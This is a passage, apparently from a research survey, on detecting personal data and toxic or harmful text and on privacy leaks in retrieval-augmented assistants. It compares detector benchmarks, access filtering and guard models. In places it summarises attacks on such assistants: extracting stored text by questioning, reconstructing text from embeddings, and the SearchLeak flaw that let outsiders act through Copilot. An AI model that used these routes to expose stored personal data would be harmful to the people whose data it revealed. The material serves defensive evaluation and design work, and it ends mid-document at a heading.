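The two general language models received written instructions about the task, while Privacy Filter and Presidio could use only their built-in categories. This difference helps explain the ranking, but not why Privacy Filter loses two-thirds of its score under exact matching and falls behind GLiNER. The drop may be partly because the benchmark labels every full name three times, as a full name, a first name and a last name, and Privacy Filter cannot return overlapping spans. A stray space at the edge of a span also breaks an exact match, and Hsu and Berlin trimmed such spaces before comparing spans in their own test.

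*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) reports the lowest scores. Jha merged ten public datasets and tested eight systems on 1,398 records. Presidio scored highest, with an F1 of 0.1385. Privacy Filter was not tested. A detection counted as correct only if it had the exact boundaries and the right category out of 48. Of the 3,383 labelled items, 873 were financial-reporting terms such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data.

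The results don't fit well with Jha's conclusion that each system works only in the domain it was trained for. One of the eight systems was trained on the same source of financial terms, yet its overall recall was 0.0213, or about 72 items. Even if all 72 were financial terms, it found only 8% of the financial terms. Presidio's F1 for email addresses was 0.13, although they are among the easiest identifiers to detect. The merged labels also keep "person" and "name" as separate categories, so a detector can find a name and still get the category wrong. PIIBench shows how hard it is to combine datasets, but its scores are a poor guide to how many identifiers these systems would miss in use.

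### Recall with few false alarms

Hsu and Berlin set thresholds on 100,000 real conversations from WildChat. For each detector and category, they chose the lowest threshold with a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, so a detector could wrongly report a passport number, for example, in at most about 100 conversations. They then measured recall on AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII, once with the original labels and once with the labels GPT-5 Mini produced from their definitions.

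The two researchers built one of the detectors in the comparison, and it won. On AI4Privacy, the results for the five categories that it shares with NVIDIA's GLiNER model were:

| Identifier | Cisco, new labels | Cisco, original labels | NVIDIA, new labels | NVIDIA, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 0.923 | 0.237 | 0.494 | 0.126 |
| Tax number | 0.854 | 0.394 | 0.637 | 0.243 |
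| Payment card number | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.685 | 0.573 |
| Phone number | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.808 | 0.743 |
| Email address | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The recall of Cisco's detector for Social Security numbers differs by 69 percentage points between the two sets of labels, although the texts, the threshold and the detector's output are the same in both columns. Recall for email addresses hardly changes because labellers can identify them by their form, whereas a nine-digit number counts as a Social Security number only if the labeller thinks the text supports it.

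Hsu and Berlin checked for such support in five categories of card and government numbers by searching each text for words that name the category, such as "passport". They found one in 54.2% of the examples that both sets of labels marked positive, but in only 0.24% of those that only the original labels marked positive. This is good evidence that the new labels follow the written definitions. It cannot show that a developer should prefer those definitions, especially if disclosing an unexplained identity number would still be harmful.

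Cisco's detector has an advantage under the new labels because it was trained on labels made the same way. It had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with the new labels. But it also led in 9 of 14 with the original labels, which were not used to train it, so the choice of labels does not explain its whole lead.

The size of that lead depends on the dataset. On Nemotron-PII, recall for Social Security numbers was 0.991 for Cisco's detector and 0.979 for NVIDIA's, which NVIDIA had trained on other texts from that dataset. The limit on false alarms also matters. When Hsu and Berlin raised it from 0.1% to 0.5%, GLiNER2-PII's recall for payment cards on AI4Privacy rose from 0.568 to 0.815. Other detectors did better than Cisco's on some measures. Privacy Filter had higher recall for phone numbers on AI4Privacy (0.948), and GLiNER2-PII had a higher exact-match F1 on that dataset (0.851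 against 0.816).

Most of the identifiers that the competing models missed had been detected but given the wrong category. One GLiNER model labelled a German payment card number as a tax number, and another labelled it as a phone number. An application that masks every detection would still have hidden the number, but one that blocks payment cards and only logs phone numbers would have let it through if it was labelled as a phone number.

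### The dispute over SPY

Privacy Filter's precision is very low on SPY, the set of synthetic legal and medical questions. OpenAI measured 0.414 when scoring by token, and Uppala measured 0.324 on the medical questions and 0.314 on the legal ones when scoring by exact span. Taken at face value, Uppala's figures mean that about two in three of the model's detections are wrong.

However, SPY labels only the asker's details, so correct detections can count as false alarms. If a patient writes, "I'm Ruth Cole. My sister Dana, on 555 0142, has the same rash," only "Ruth Cole" is labelled. A detector that marks both names and the phone number has perfect recall but a precision of one in three, though most developers who screen for personal data would want all three marked.

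OpenAI gives this as the reason for the low precision. Training Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training examples raised precision to 0.963 and recall to 0.960, which supports this explanation because the model evidently could learn the dataset's rule. But training on texts from the same dataset would also remove ordinary errors, so the improvement does not show how many of the original false alarms came from the rule.

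GPT-4o's results suggest that the rule is not the whole explanation. Uppala reports that GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.702 and a recall of 0.949 on the medical questions, which imply a precision of about 0.56 with the same labels. Some of Privacy Filter's extra false alarms may be spans with slightly wrong boundaries, and others may be real mistakes. Finding the proportions would require labeling the other people in SPY's texts and scoring Privacy Filter again.

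The labelling rule also cannot explain why Privacy Filter missed about a fifth of the identifiers. OpenAI attributes these misses to unusual types of account number in the dataset.

### Errors by type of identifier

Email addresses are consistently easy on most datasets, and names and street addresses are much less reliable. In Uppala's tests, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.969 for email addresses on AI4Privacy and 0.975 on English customer-support texts. For names, it fell from 0.777 to 0.394 between the same two datasets, and for addresses from 0.853 to 0.304. (The paper's averages for each type do not match the individual results printed above them, so the individual results are the safer guide.)

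For many identifiers, recall depends on the surrounding words. OpenAI tested this on about 1,200 invented English examples in each of three versions. The clue came first in one version ("This is my home landline number:"), after the identifier in another, and nowhere in the last. Recall was:

| Identifier | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
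| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Person's name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Private date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Password or key | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

Some misses in the last column are understandable, since a date on its own may not relate to any person. The drop when the clue comes second is harder to explain, because the model has access to the text on both sides.

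Formatting also has a large effect on accuracy. In OpenAI's tests with unusual spacing inside identifiers, recall was 0.631 and precision was 0.699. When line breaks interrupted the identifiers, recall was 0.812 and precision was 0.453. The samples were small, with 270 and 219 examples respectively.

### Errors by language

On PII-Masking-300k, Privacy Filter's F1 varies little by language, from 0.914 in Dutch to 0.934 in English. OpenAI also generated test texts in 13 other languages, including several that the model's training data covered poorly or not at all. Scores on these texts ranged from 0.758 in Hausa to 0.933 in Portuguese, with 0.878 in Arabic and 0.895 in Russian.

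Uppala's figures are much lower. On MultiCoNER, a dataset for finding names in general text, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.038 in Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.027 in Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic. Uppala advises against using the model for non-Latin scripts. The evidence is too limited to support this advice fully, because each of these scripts is represented by one language, and the model also scored only 0.05 in Italian and 0.07 in Portuguese, which both use Latin script. It scored 0.268 in Hindi, higher than the Latin-script average of 0.212.

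The kind of text is a more likely problem. MultiCoNER labels the names of both public and private people, but OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to mark private individuals and not public figures, so correctly ignoring a head of state would count as a miss. Uppala attributes the low scores to unfamiliar text and rules out a mismatch of categories, but "person" and "private person" are different categories. The results still give a developer with Ukrainian documents good reason to test the model before relying on it.

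The comparison by Hsu and Berlin avoids this problem because it covers only numbers that both sets of labels accept. Cisco's detector, the best in the test, had a recall of at least 0.969 for payment card, Social Security and tax numbers in the six European languages. In Hindi and Telugu its recall was 0.653 and 0.654, so it missed about a third of these numbers. NVIDIA's GLiNER model scored 0.411 and 0.506 in those two languages.

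### Errors by sensitivity and form

Vats and colleagues divided identifiers into high, middle and low tiers. The high tier includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. The middle tier includes names and account numbers, and the low tier includes details such as a person's city or job title. Presidio's recall was 0.23 in the low tier and 0.07 in the high tier. The other four detectors did best in the high tier, with recall of 0.42 for GLiNER, 0.57 for Privacy Filter, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

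Presidio is weak here because no pattern or checksum can find a sentence about someone's faith. The language models' strong results are less certain because, as Vats and colleagues point out, invented texts may state religion or illness more plainly than real ones do. Much of Privacy Filter's 0.57 comes from its broad categories for identity and account numbers, and it still has difficulty detecting religion. The tiers are also debatable. Two annotators agreed on 90.5% of cases, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and would be 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25.

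The benchmark also separates complete identifiers from partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 23% of the complete identifiers and 2% of the partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial identifiers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Recall was lower for masked identifiers, but this category includes placeholders such as "[NAME]". Missing a placeholder lowers a detector's recall without exposing anyone, and OpenAI deliberately excludes them from what Privacy Filter should mark.

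### Conversations with several turns

Most of these tests use single texts, but a chatbot receives identifiers over several messages. PII-TRACE, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers such conversations. Hsu and Berlin cite it as evidence that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag much harmless traffic, so they set their own thresholds on real conversations.

Detectors are also likely to miss identifiers when the evidence is spread over several turns. If the assistant asks for a phone number and the user replies with digits alone, a detector that reads only the reply lacks the context that identifies them as a phone number. In OpenAI's test, Privacy Filter found 32% of phone numbers under that condition, compared with 92% when the context came first. Including the assistant's question would restore the context, but the detector would have to check more text for every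 message.

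## When an identifier in an answer counts as a leak

A detector can find a phone number in an answer without any information about who will read it. Suppose Ines Duarte, who runs the night shift in a company's warehouse, gave the personnel department her private mobile number on an emergency-contact form. The company later added the form to the documents its assistant can search. Three people ask the assistant how to reach her, and all three get the same reply, which includes her private number.

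Suppose three people ask for the phone number Duarte gave on a form, and the application gives it to each of them. The first is an HR officer, who asks because Duarte has not turned up for work and nobody has heard from her. The form collects numbers for this purpose, so the reply is not a leak. The second is a colleague who wants to swap shifts. The reply to him is a leak, even though he works for the same company, because Duarte did not give her number for that purpose. The third is a customer complaining about a late delivery, who has even less claim to the number. An identifier detector returns the same span, category and score for all three replies.

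These verdicts can be reversed by where the assistant found the number and why the person wants it. If Duarte includes the number in her email signature to customers, and the assistant found it there, giving it to the customer is probably harmless. If the HR officer wants to sell her insurance, giving him the number becomes a misuse of her data, even though he still has the right to open the form.

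To decide whether an answer is a leak, an application therefore has to know who is asking, what that person may read, which document the passage came from, and why the organisation collected the data. A login and a list of file permissions can supply the first two, and the index can store the source of each chunk. The purpose is harder to get because few documents state it in a form software can use, and users seldom explain why they are asking.

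Xu and colleagues' definition of disclosure depends on what the reader is allowed to see. They define protected knowledge as stored content that the application may use to support an answer but must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. Disclosure is the release or reconstruction of that content beyond those limits. For example, a policy might allow the assistant to use individual salaries to calculate an average but not to list them. If the average for a two-person team is 41,000, a member who earns 38,000 can work out that the other earns 2 × 41,000 − 38,000 = 44,000, so the answer discloses that salary without stating it.

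### Contextual integrity

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a general account of such cases, which she called contextual integrity. In this account, people share information within social contexts such as medicine, employment or friendship, and each context has norms about who may pass on what. Sharing information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, so sharing the same fact can be proper in one context and a violation in another.

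The theory describes a flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition for passing the information on. When Duarte filled in the form, she was both the subject and the sender, the personnel department was the recipient, the information was a private phone number, and the condition was that the department use it only in an emergency. The reply to her colleague changes the recipient and breaks the condition. The HR officer who sells insurance breaks only the condition. An identifier detector supplies the type of information and perhaps the subject, but not the sender, the recipient or the transmission principle.

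A developer can use contextual integrity to work out what a rule has to specify, but still has to find out what the norms are. Employees at a ten-person firm may all have each other's mobile numbers, while a hospital may forbid sharing them. Existing norms can also be bad. Nissenbaum treats a break with established norms as a violation unless someone shows that the new flow of information better serves the aims of the context and wider moral values. People have to settle such disputes before software can apply the result.

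### People identifiable without a listed identifier

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can single them out directly or indirectly, for example by a name or number, or by features of their physical, economic or social identity. *LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that covers only information that can identify an individual uniquely. A diagnosis does not identify anyone by itself, but it is personal data under the GDPR if the reader can tell whose it is.

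Suppose a memo says, "The anaesthetist at the Millbrook clinic went on sick leave on 3 March." The clinic has four anaesthetists, and only one went on leave that day. Anyone with the staff rota can identify her, so the sentence discloses health information about a particular person without a name, address or number. A detector might mark the date, but hiding it still leaves only four candidates. Hiding the town does not help if the reader knows which clinic wrote the memo.

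Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the data's holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A colleague could quickly recognise the person described in a memo, even if a stranger might not. Replacing names with codes does not make the data anonymous for an organisation that keeps the list matching codes to names.

Duarte's number is personal data in all three replies, including the proper one to the HR officer, so the GDPR's definition of personal data alone does not determine which replies are leaks. The regulation's principle of purpose limitation is more relevant. It requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them.

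### Stored data in answers

In an early study of such exposure, *The Good and the Bad* (2024), Zeng and colleagues showed that a person could obtain private text from a retrieval-augmented application's documents even if they could only ask it questions. They also found that retrieval made the model less likely to reveal text memorised from its training data. However, Panebianco and colleagues point out that some such experiments use the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, which are also in the training data of many language models. An email in an answer may therefore have come from either the retrieved documents or the training data.

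Research on privacy in these applications then grew quickly. Of the 72 papers that Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *SoK*, 3 date from 2023 and 51 from 2024. They found that private data can leak from the documents, the index of embeddings, the retrieved passages, the answers and the users' own questions. An attacker who obtains embeddings may be able to reconstruct some of the original text, although organisations may believe that embeddings hide it. Questions and answers can leak through logs and stored conversations. If an HR officer asks about a named employee's illness and the application saves the exchange for reuse, a later user may receive part of it.

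Some attackers only want to find out whether a particular document is in the store. That alone can cause harm if the store contains disciplinary cases. The same kind of test can also protect people. Xu and colleagues describe S-RAG, a method that checks whether an application's index contains a given user's personal data.

These studies show that answers can reveal stored data, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Bodea and colleagues found very few tests on live systems, and many of the test datasets came from unrelated research, such as general question answering. The results are also hard to combine. According to Xu and colleagues, some papers report how well an attacker can guess whether a record is present, while others count exact copies of text or measure the share of personal identifiers recovered.

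### Masking documents before indexing

If the software masks Duarte's number before it computes embeddings, the index never contains the number, so neither a jailbreak nor a bug in the application can retrieve it from the index. Masking is therefore the safest common control for data that no user of the assistant needs.

The drawback is that the HR officer cannot get the number either. Masking names also makes the search less reliable, because a question about Duarte's training record no longer has a name to match. Bodea and colleagues warn that removing personal data from the source text can degrade the embeddings, the retrieved passages and the answers. A developer can reduce the damage by giving each person a consistent code, such as "Employee 17", so that the documents about one person remain connected. But the more details are linked to that code, the easier it becomes to recognise the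 person.

Any identifier that the detector misses stays in the index for every user. In a store with 100,000 phone numbers, a detector with 95% recall would leave 5,000 in place. The sentence about the anaesthetist would probably remain too, at least in part. Rewriting or summarising the documents might remove more of these clues, but it can also remove the facts that make a document worth retrieving.

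### Filtering the search by access rights

An application can instead store a list of permitted readers with each chunk and search only the chunks that the current user may open. The search then returns the emergency form for the HR officer but not for the colleague or the customer. When either of them asks, the model does not receive the form, so it cannot copy the number from it, however they word the question.

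The filter has to run as part of the search. If the software first selects the five closest chunks and then removes three that the user isn't allowed to read, the model gets only two, even if the index contains other useful passages the user could see. The software also has to update the index whenever someone changes jobs or an owner changes a document's permissions. Even then, a filter that works on whole documents can withhold too much. If the emergency form is an appendix to the fire-safety manual, the company has to either hide the manual from the colleague or show him the form.

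Access filtering works only if the permissions behind it are set correctly. Bodea and colleagues note that employees in many organisations may have unrestricted access to all stored documents. A folder left unrestricted by mistake may do little harm while nobody opens it, but an assistant can retrieve its contents in response to an ordinary question. An application can also bypass the filter if it stores its answer to the HR officer and reuses it when the colleague asks the same question. Some applications also follow links from one record to another. Retrieval Pivot, a method included in Xu and colleagues' survey, checks the user's rights at every link.

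The filter also fails when an outsider gets the assistant to act with an authorised user's rights. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) covers one such flaw in the company's office assistant, known as SearchLeak. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the flaw could have exposed data from a victim's mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint. Microsoft has since fixed it.

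### Screening the answer

Unlike the other two controls, a check on the answer can catch a number that the model memorised in training. It also leaves the documents intact, so the application can still use Duarte's record to answer a harmless question about her department. But a check that looks only for identifiers also hides her number from the HR officer. To make an exception for him, the check needs his identity and the source of the number.

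Answer screening happens only after the private passage has reached the model, and perhaps a log or another company's servers. A refusal can also disclose personal data. For example, "I cannot share Ines Duarte's disciplinary file" confirms that she has one. Screening is also likely to miss facts about a person the answer never names.

The table shows the results of applying the three controls to the cases above, assuming that the detectors find every phone number, that only HR staff may open the emergency form, and that the answer check does not depend on who is asking.

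| Request | Masking before indexing | Access filtering | Answer screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR officer, in an emergency | Number hidden, wrongly | Number shown | Number hidden, wrongly |
| Colleague, to swap shifts | Number hidden | Number hidden | Number hidden |
| Customer, about a delivery | Number hidden | Number hidden | Number hidden |
| HR officer, to sell insurance | Number hidden | Number shown, wrongly | Number hidden |
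| Colleague, about a memo on the anaesthetist that all staff may read | Illness shown, wrongly | Illness shown, wrongly | Illness shown, wrongly |

Access filtering gives the best result for the first three requests, and a developer could add an answer check based on the user's rights. But Bodea and colleagues found no experiments that tested several controls in sequence, and few proposals that accounted for what a particular user is entitled to know.

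They also scored how thoroughly researchers had tested each control. The score averages the shares of papers that have public code, test on more than one dataset, and discuss the cost of deployment. Guardrails on answers scored 0.42, masking documents 0.23 and access control for the index 0.17. These scores measure the quality of the research rather than how well a control works, so the higher score for guardrails does not show that they protect people better. Their literature search ended in July 2025. The later survey by Xu and colleagues classes 19 of 56 defence papers as mainly about access control and confidentiality, but many of these concern encryption or added noise rather than users' permissions.

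### Judging the passage and the answer together

Panebianco and colleagues tested answer checks that try to recognise a leak rather than the mere presence of an identifier. Their formal definition, however, is still close to presence. An application leaks if a personal detail π from a retrieved document appears in the answer *a*. For a question *q* and retrieved passages *C*, they define the privacy risk as

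*R* = E_*q*[Σ_π P(π ∈ *a* | *q*, *C*)],

where E_*q* is the average over the questions that users ask. They call *R* a probability, but it is really the expected number of exposed details per question. A question that always returns a list of twenty phone numbers contributes 20. The formula also has no term for the user, so the number that the HR officer needs in an emergency counts as much as the one sent to the customer. Limiting the sum to details that the user may not see would fix this, provided that someone could list them. Panebianco and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write down a complete list of sensitive details, which is why they use examples from past conversations instead.

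The researchers built a test store of 1,000 invoices, 1,000 prescriptions, 100 work emails and a few other documents, all with invented personal details, which avoids the problem with the Enron emails. They put each question to an assistant twice, once with an instruction not to reveal personal data and once without, and a person labelled the resulting 1,048 exchanges. An answer counted as a leak only if it added to what the question already revealed about someone. Repeating a name from the question was therefore not a leak unless the answer also supplied something new about that person, such as an email address.

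Several of the checks were general language models acting as judges. Each judge received the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. Because the user could not see the passages, the judge was told to use them only to decide whether the answer exposed private information. If the assistant had refused to answer, the exchange was safe even if the passages were full of personal data. In the examples included in the instructions, naming a company's chief executive was safe because the name was public. Saying that two employees had discussed internal audit findings in a private email exchange was unsafe, although the findings are not an identifier and the question had already named both employees.

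LeakSealer, the system that Panebianco and colleagues propose, instead computes an embedding of each past question and answer (an appendix also lists the retrieved passages among the inputs) and compresses it from 1,024 numbers to 50. It then reduces the 50 numbers to 10 and groups similar exchanges. A person reviews and labels a few representatives of each group and any exchanges that fit no group, and the software gives the rest of each group the same label as its representatives. The system then trains a small conventional classifier on the 50-number versions to check new exchanges, which needs much less computation than running a second language model.

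On new exchanges from the same dataset, the results were:

| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakSealer | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Ministral 8B as judge | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) as judge | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Even the best judge missed about two in five leaks despite having the passages, the question and the answer. This may be partly because the judges had to infer the labelling rule from general instructions and a few examples. LeakSealer learned the rule from 80% of the dataset, so the comparison favours it.

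There are other reasons to expect lower scores elsewhere. The test used only about 210 exchanges, and the random split could put one version of a question in the training data and the other in the test. The experiment simulated the human reviewer with the correct labels, whereas a real one would make mistakes. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that LeakSealer flagged about 13% of the harmless exchanges and that about half of the test exchanges were leaks, far more than a company would expect in normal use.

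When Panebianco and colleagues used the groups alone to label past exchanges, only 75% of the labels were correct. Yet the classifier, trained on labels spread through groups in this way, was correct for 91% of new exchanges. A classifier can average out some random errors in its training labels, but a gap this large is hard to explain, and the result needs independent replication.

The past conversations at Duarte's company would also include nearly identical questions and answers from HR officers and from colleagues, some proper and some leaks. LeakSealer would give them nearly identical embeddings, so it could not learn to separate the leaks from the proper answers. A developer could add the user's role and the document's permissions to the classifier's inputs, but testing that design would require a dataset that records who asked each question.

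## Detecting toxic and harmful text

Toxic text is abusive in its wording, whereas harmful content could lead to injury, crime or other damage, however polite it is. For example, "You can safely double the dose if the pain comes back" is friendly but could kill a patient if the drug is dangerous at that dose. Harm also depends on context. "He called her a worthless idiot" contains an insult, but it harms nobody in a report on workplace bullying. The two categories overlap in threats and incitement, but a detector built for one can miss much of the other.

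Harmful text can be hard even for a person to recognise when it is polite. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to hide risk from anyone who relies on the valuation. The request contains no rude words for a toxicity classifier to detect, and a general guard model may not identify the financial meaning of "haircuts". *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists one English dataset, LifeTox, that covers this kind of hidden harm in requests for advice.

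Developers mostly use classifiers trained on people's ratings to find toxic language, and guard models to find harmful content.

### Classifiers trained on people's ratings

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. A developer sends a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity.

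To build a classifier of this type, developers ask several people to rate each of many comments and train a model to predict the ratings. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, describe the process for a Polish classifier. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts, about seven or eight per text, in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. For each text and category, training reduces the value of

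loss = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *s* is the share of raters who chose the category and *p* is the model's score. The loss is lowest when *p* equals *s*. If 66% of the raters called a text hateful, training pushes the score towards 0.66 from either side. A model that learned only the majority's verdict would get the same target, 1, for this text as for one that every rater called hateful.

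The developer then picks a threshold. Bielik Guard's default is 0.5, and a homework helper for children might use a lower one. If a developer wants a new category, people have to rate texts for it, and the model has to be retrained.

Perspective's score is harder to interpret. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, it does not measure how severe a comment is or how many raters would object to it. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in almost any real stream of text. Researchers have chosen their own thresholds, often without reporting them. The published definition of toxicity also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's raters could label a training comment toxic for either reason.

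Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation does not mention. News site comments are often shorter than that, but a retrieved passage of several paragraphs is longer, so abuse in its second half does not affect the score.

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, runs on the developer's own computer. Its training data came from comments in three public Jigsaw competitions, so it shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

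### Guard models that read a policy

A guard model receives a written definition of the risk together with the text. For Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues use an input with four parts, in this order: an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation, the definition of the risk, and the question of whether the message is harmful under that definition. The model has to answer "Yes" or "No". To screen for something new, such as advice on avoiding tax, a developer can write a new definition without changing the model.

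The model still needs training to apply such definitions. Padhi and colleagues took prompts from an existing collection, had language models answer them, and paid three people to label each of 7,000 prompt-answer pairs. For the last batch, they chose 1,000 examples that an early version of the guard had classified with the least certainty. They also generated artificial examples. Some were harmless questions that look dangerous because of a double meaning, a figure of speech or a historical subject, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Others were harmful requests that a language model had reworded to make their purpose less obvious.

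Meta's Llama Guard introduced this way of using a language model as a classifier. Its third version checks messages against fourteen hazard categories, and developers can change the list in the input. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and adds a "controversial" verdict between "safe" and "unsafe". Developers can block or allow controversial messages, depending on how strict the application needs to be.

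Developers can give the two gpt-oss-safeguard models a whole policy, including its exceptions and borderline cases. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI trained the models to reason from the policy before they label a text, and developers can read that reasoning. The models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained this tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding consistent judgements on texts that came with a policy and a label. The article adds that OpenAI can now change a policy in use faster than it could retrain a classifier.

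The reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when developers have too few labelled examples to train one, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI also concedes, according to TechInformed, that a classifier trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks. The reasoning models therefore fit best as the slower second stage of a cascade.

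Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's own test with several policies, and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate. These scores are not comparable with accuracy on a single yes-or-no question, but they hardly suggest that a guard model will reliably apply any policy it can read. Editing one sentence of a policy may also change verdicts on texts that the sentence was never meant to affect. Hartmann and colleagues add that the definition of harm now depends on whoever writes the prompt, and that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than companies tracked model versions. An edited policy therefore needs a version number and a new run of the tests.

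### How accurate they are

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, tested seven detectors on posts about otome games, a genre of romance games aimed mainly at women. Two annotators who had played such games for more than six years labelled 4,308 posts from Reddit and the Chinese site Weibo. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84. The Reddit results for five of the detectors were:

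| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| COLD | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini with a prompt | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o with the same prompt | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

COLD, a classifier for Chinese text, found none of the toxic posts on Reddit but still had higher accuracy than Perspective, because only about 4.5% of the labelled posts were toxic. In 1,000 such posts, Perspective would find about 18 of the 45 toxic ones and wrongly flag about 53 others.

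Zhang and colleagues gave Perspective an advantage by setting its threshold to the value that produced the best F1 on the same posts used to test it. But the labels put it at a disadvantage, because the annotators did not count swearing or strong dissatisfaction with a game as toxic unless the post attacked a person, group or character. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is wider, so some of Perspective's false alarms were probably rude comments that it was built to detect.

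The researchers built the prompted language-model detectors themselves and chose the prompt by its F1 on the two sites, so its results are probably a little optimistic too. With the same prompt, the larger model, GPT-4o, found only a tenth of the toxic posts. A developer who switches models has to test the prompt again with the new one.

(The Weibo figures are less clear. The paper gives the toxic share of the labelled posts there as 18.5%, but the accuracy, precision and recall of the detectors fit a share of about 11%.)

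Guard models can also raise many false alarms on ordinary messages. Wróbel and colleagues ran several detectors on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish chatbot users. Two people judged every flagged prompt, and a third settled disagreements. Each detector was judged by its own policy, so Llama Guard was not penalized for failing to flag something that only Bielik Guard forbids. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

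| Detector | Prompts flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Wrong flags, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 78% | 0.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 32% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 14% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11% | 17.2% |

Wróbel and colleagues call the last column the false-positive rate, but they divided the wrong flags by all 3,000 prompts rather than only the harmless ones, so the true rates are slightly higher. The smallest Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models wrongly flagged about one Polish prompt in six, and an application that blocked every flagged message would be close to unusable.

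Bielik Guard's developers ran this comparison, on the kind of text they had built it for. They could not measure recall, because nobody labelled the prompts that all the detectors had passed. Qwen3Guard and Bielik Guard each flagged 66 prompts correctly, although under different policies, so there is no clear sign that the Polish model's caution made it miss many harmful prompts. A change to the crime threshold made the smaller Bielik model flag fewer ordinary prompts, but it also reduced recall from 0.70 to 0.56 on a separate set of 520 harmful prompts, nearly all about crime.

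Specialist vocabulary, like the language a text is written in, may make harmful content harder to detect. Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 financial, medical and legal terms from Wikipedia, used GPT-4o to write harmful and harmless prompts about them, and trained a guard model on the results and more general data. On 2,275 examples that experts had checked, their model beat WildGuard, a strong general guard model, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers.

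These gains were measured on a test that the model's makers wrote with the same method as the training data. The harmful prompts came from instructions to invent misuse of a term, while the harmless ones came from questions about Wikipedia articles. A model may therefore learn to tell the two ways of writing apart, which would help little with real users. Some labels are also debatable. One "harmful" prompt asks for a quick way to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, a practice that isn't always illegal, according to the attached explanation. A betting-law website would not want its assistant to refuse that question, though a bank may well want that.

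Padhi and colleagues were also testing their own model, Granite Guardian, when they compared guard models on several public test sets. The larger Granite Guardian had an overall F1 of 0.758 and an AUC of 0.871. The best Llama Guard model had 0.723 and 0.841, and the largest model in Google's ShieldGemma family had 0.438 and 0.772. ShieldGemma's fair AUC suggests that its low F1 was largely due to its decision threshold.

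### When raters disagree

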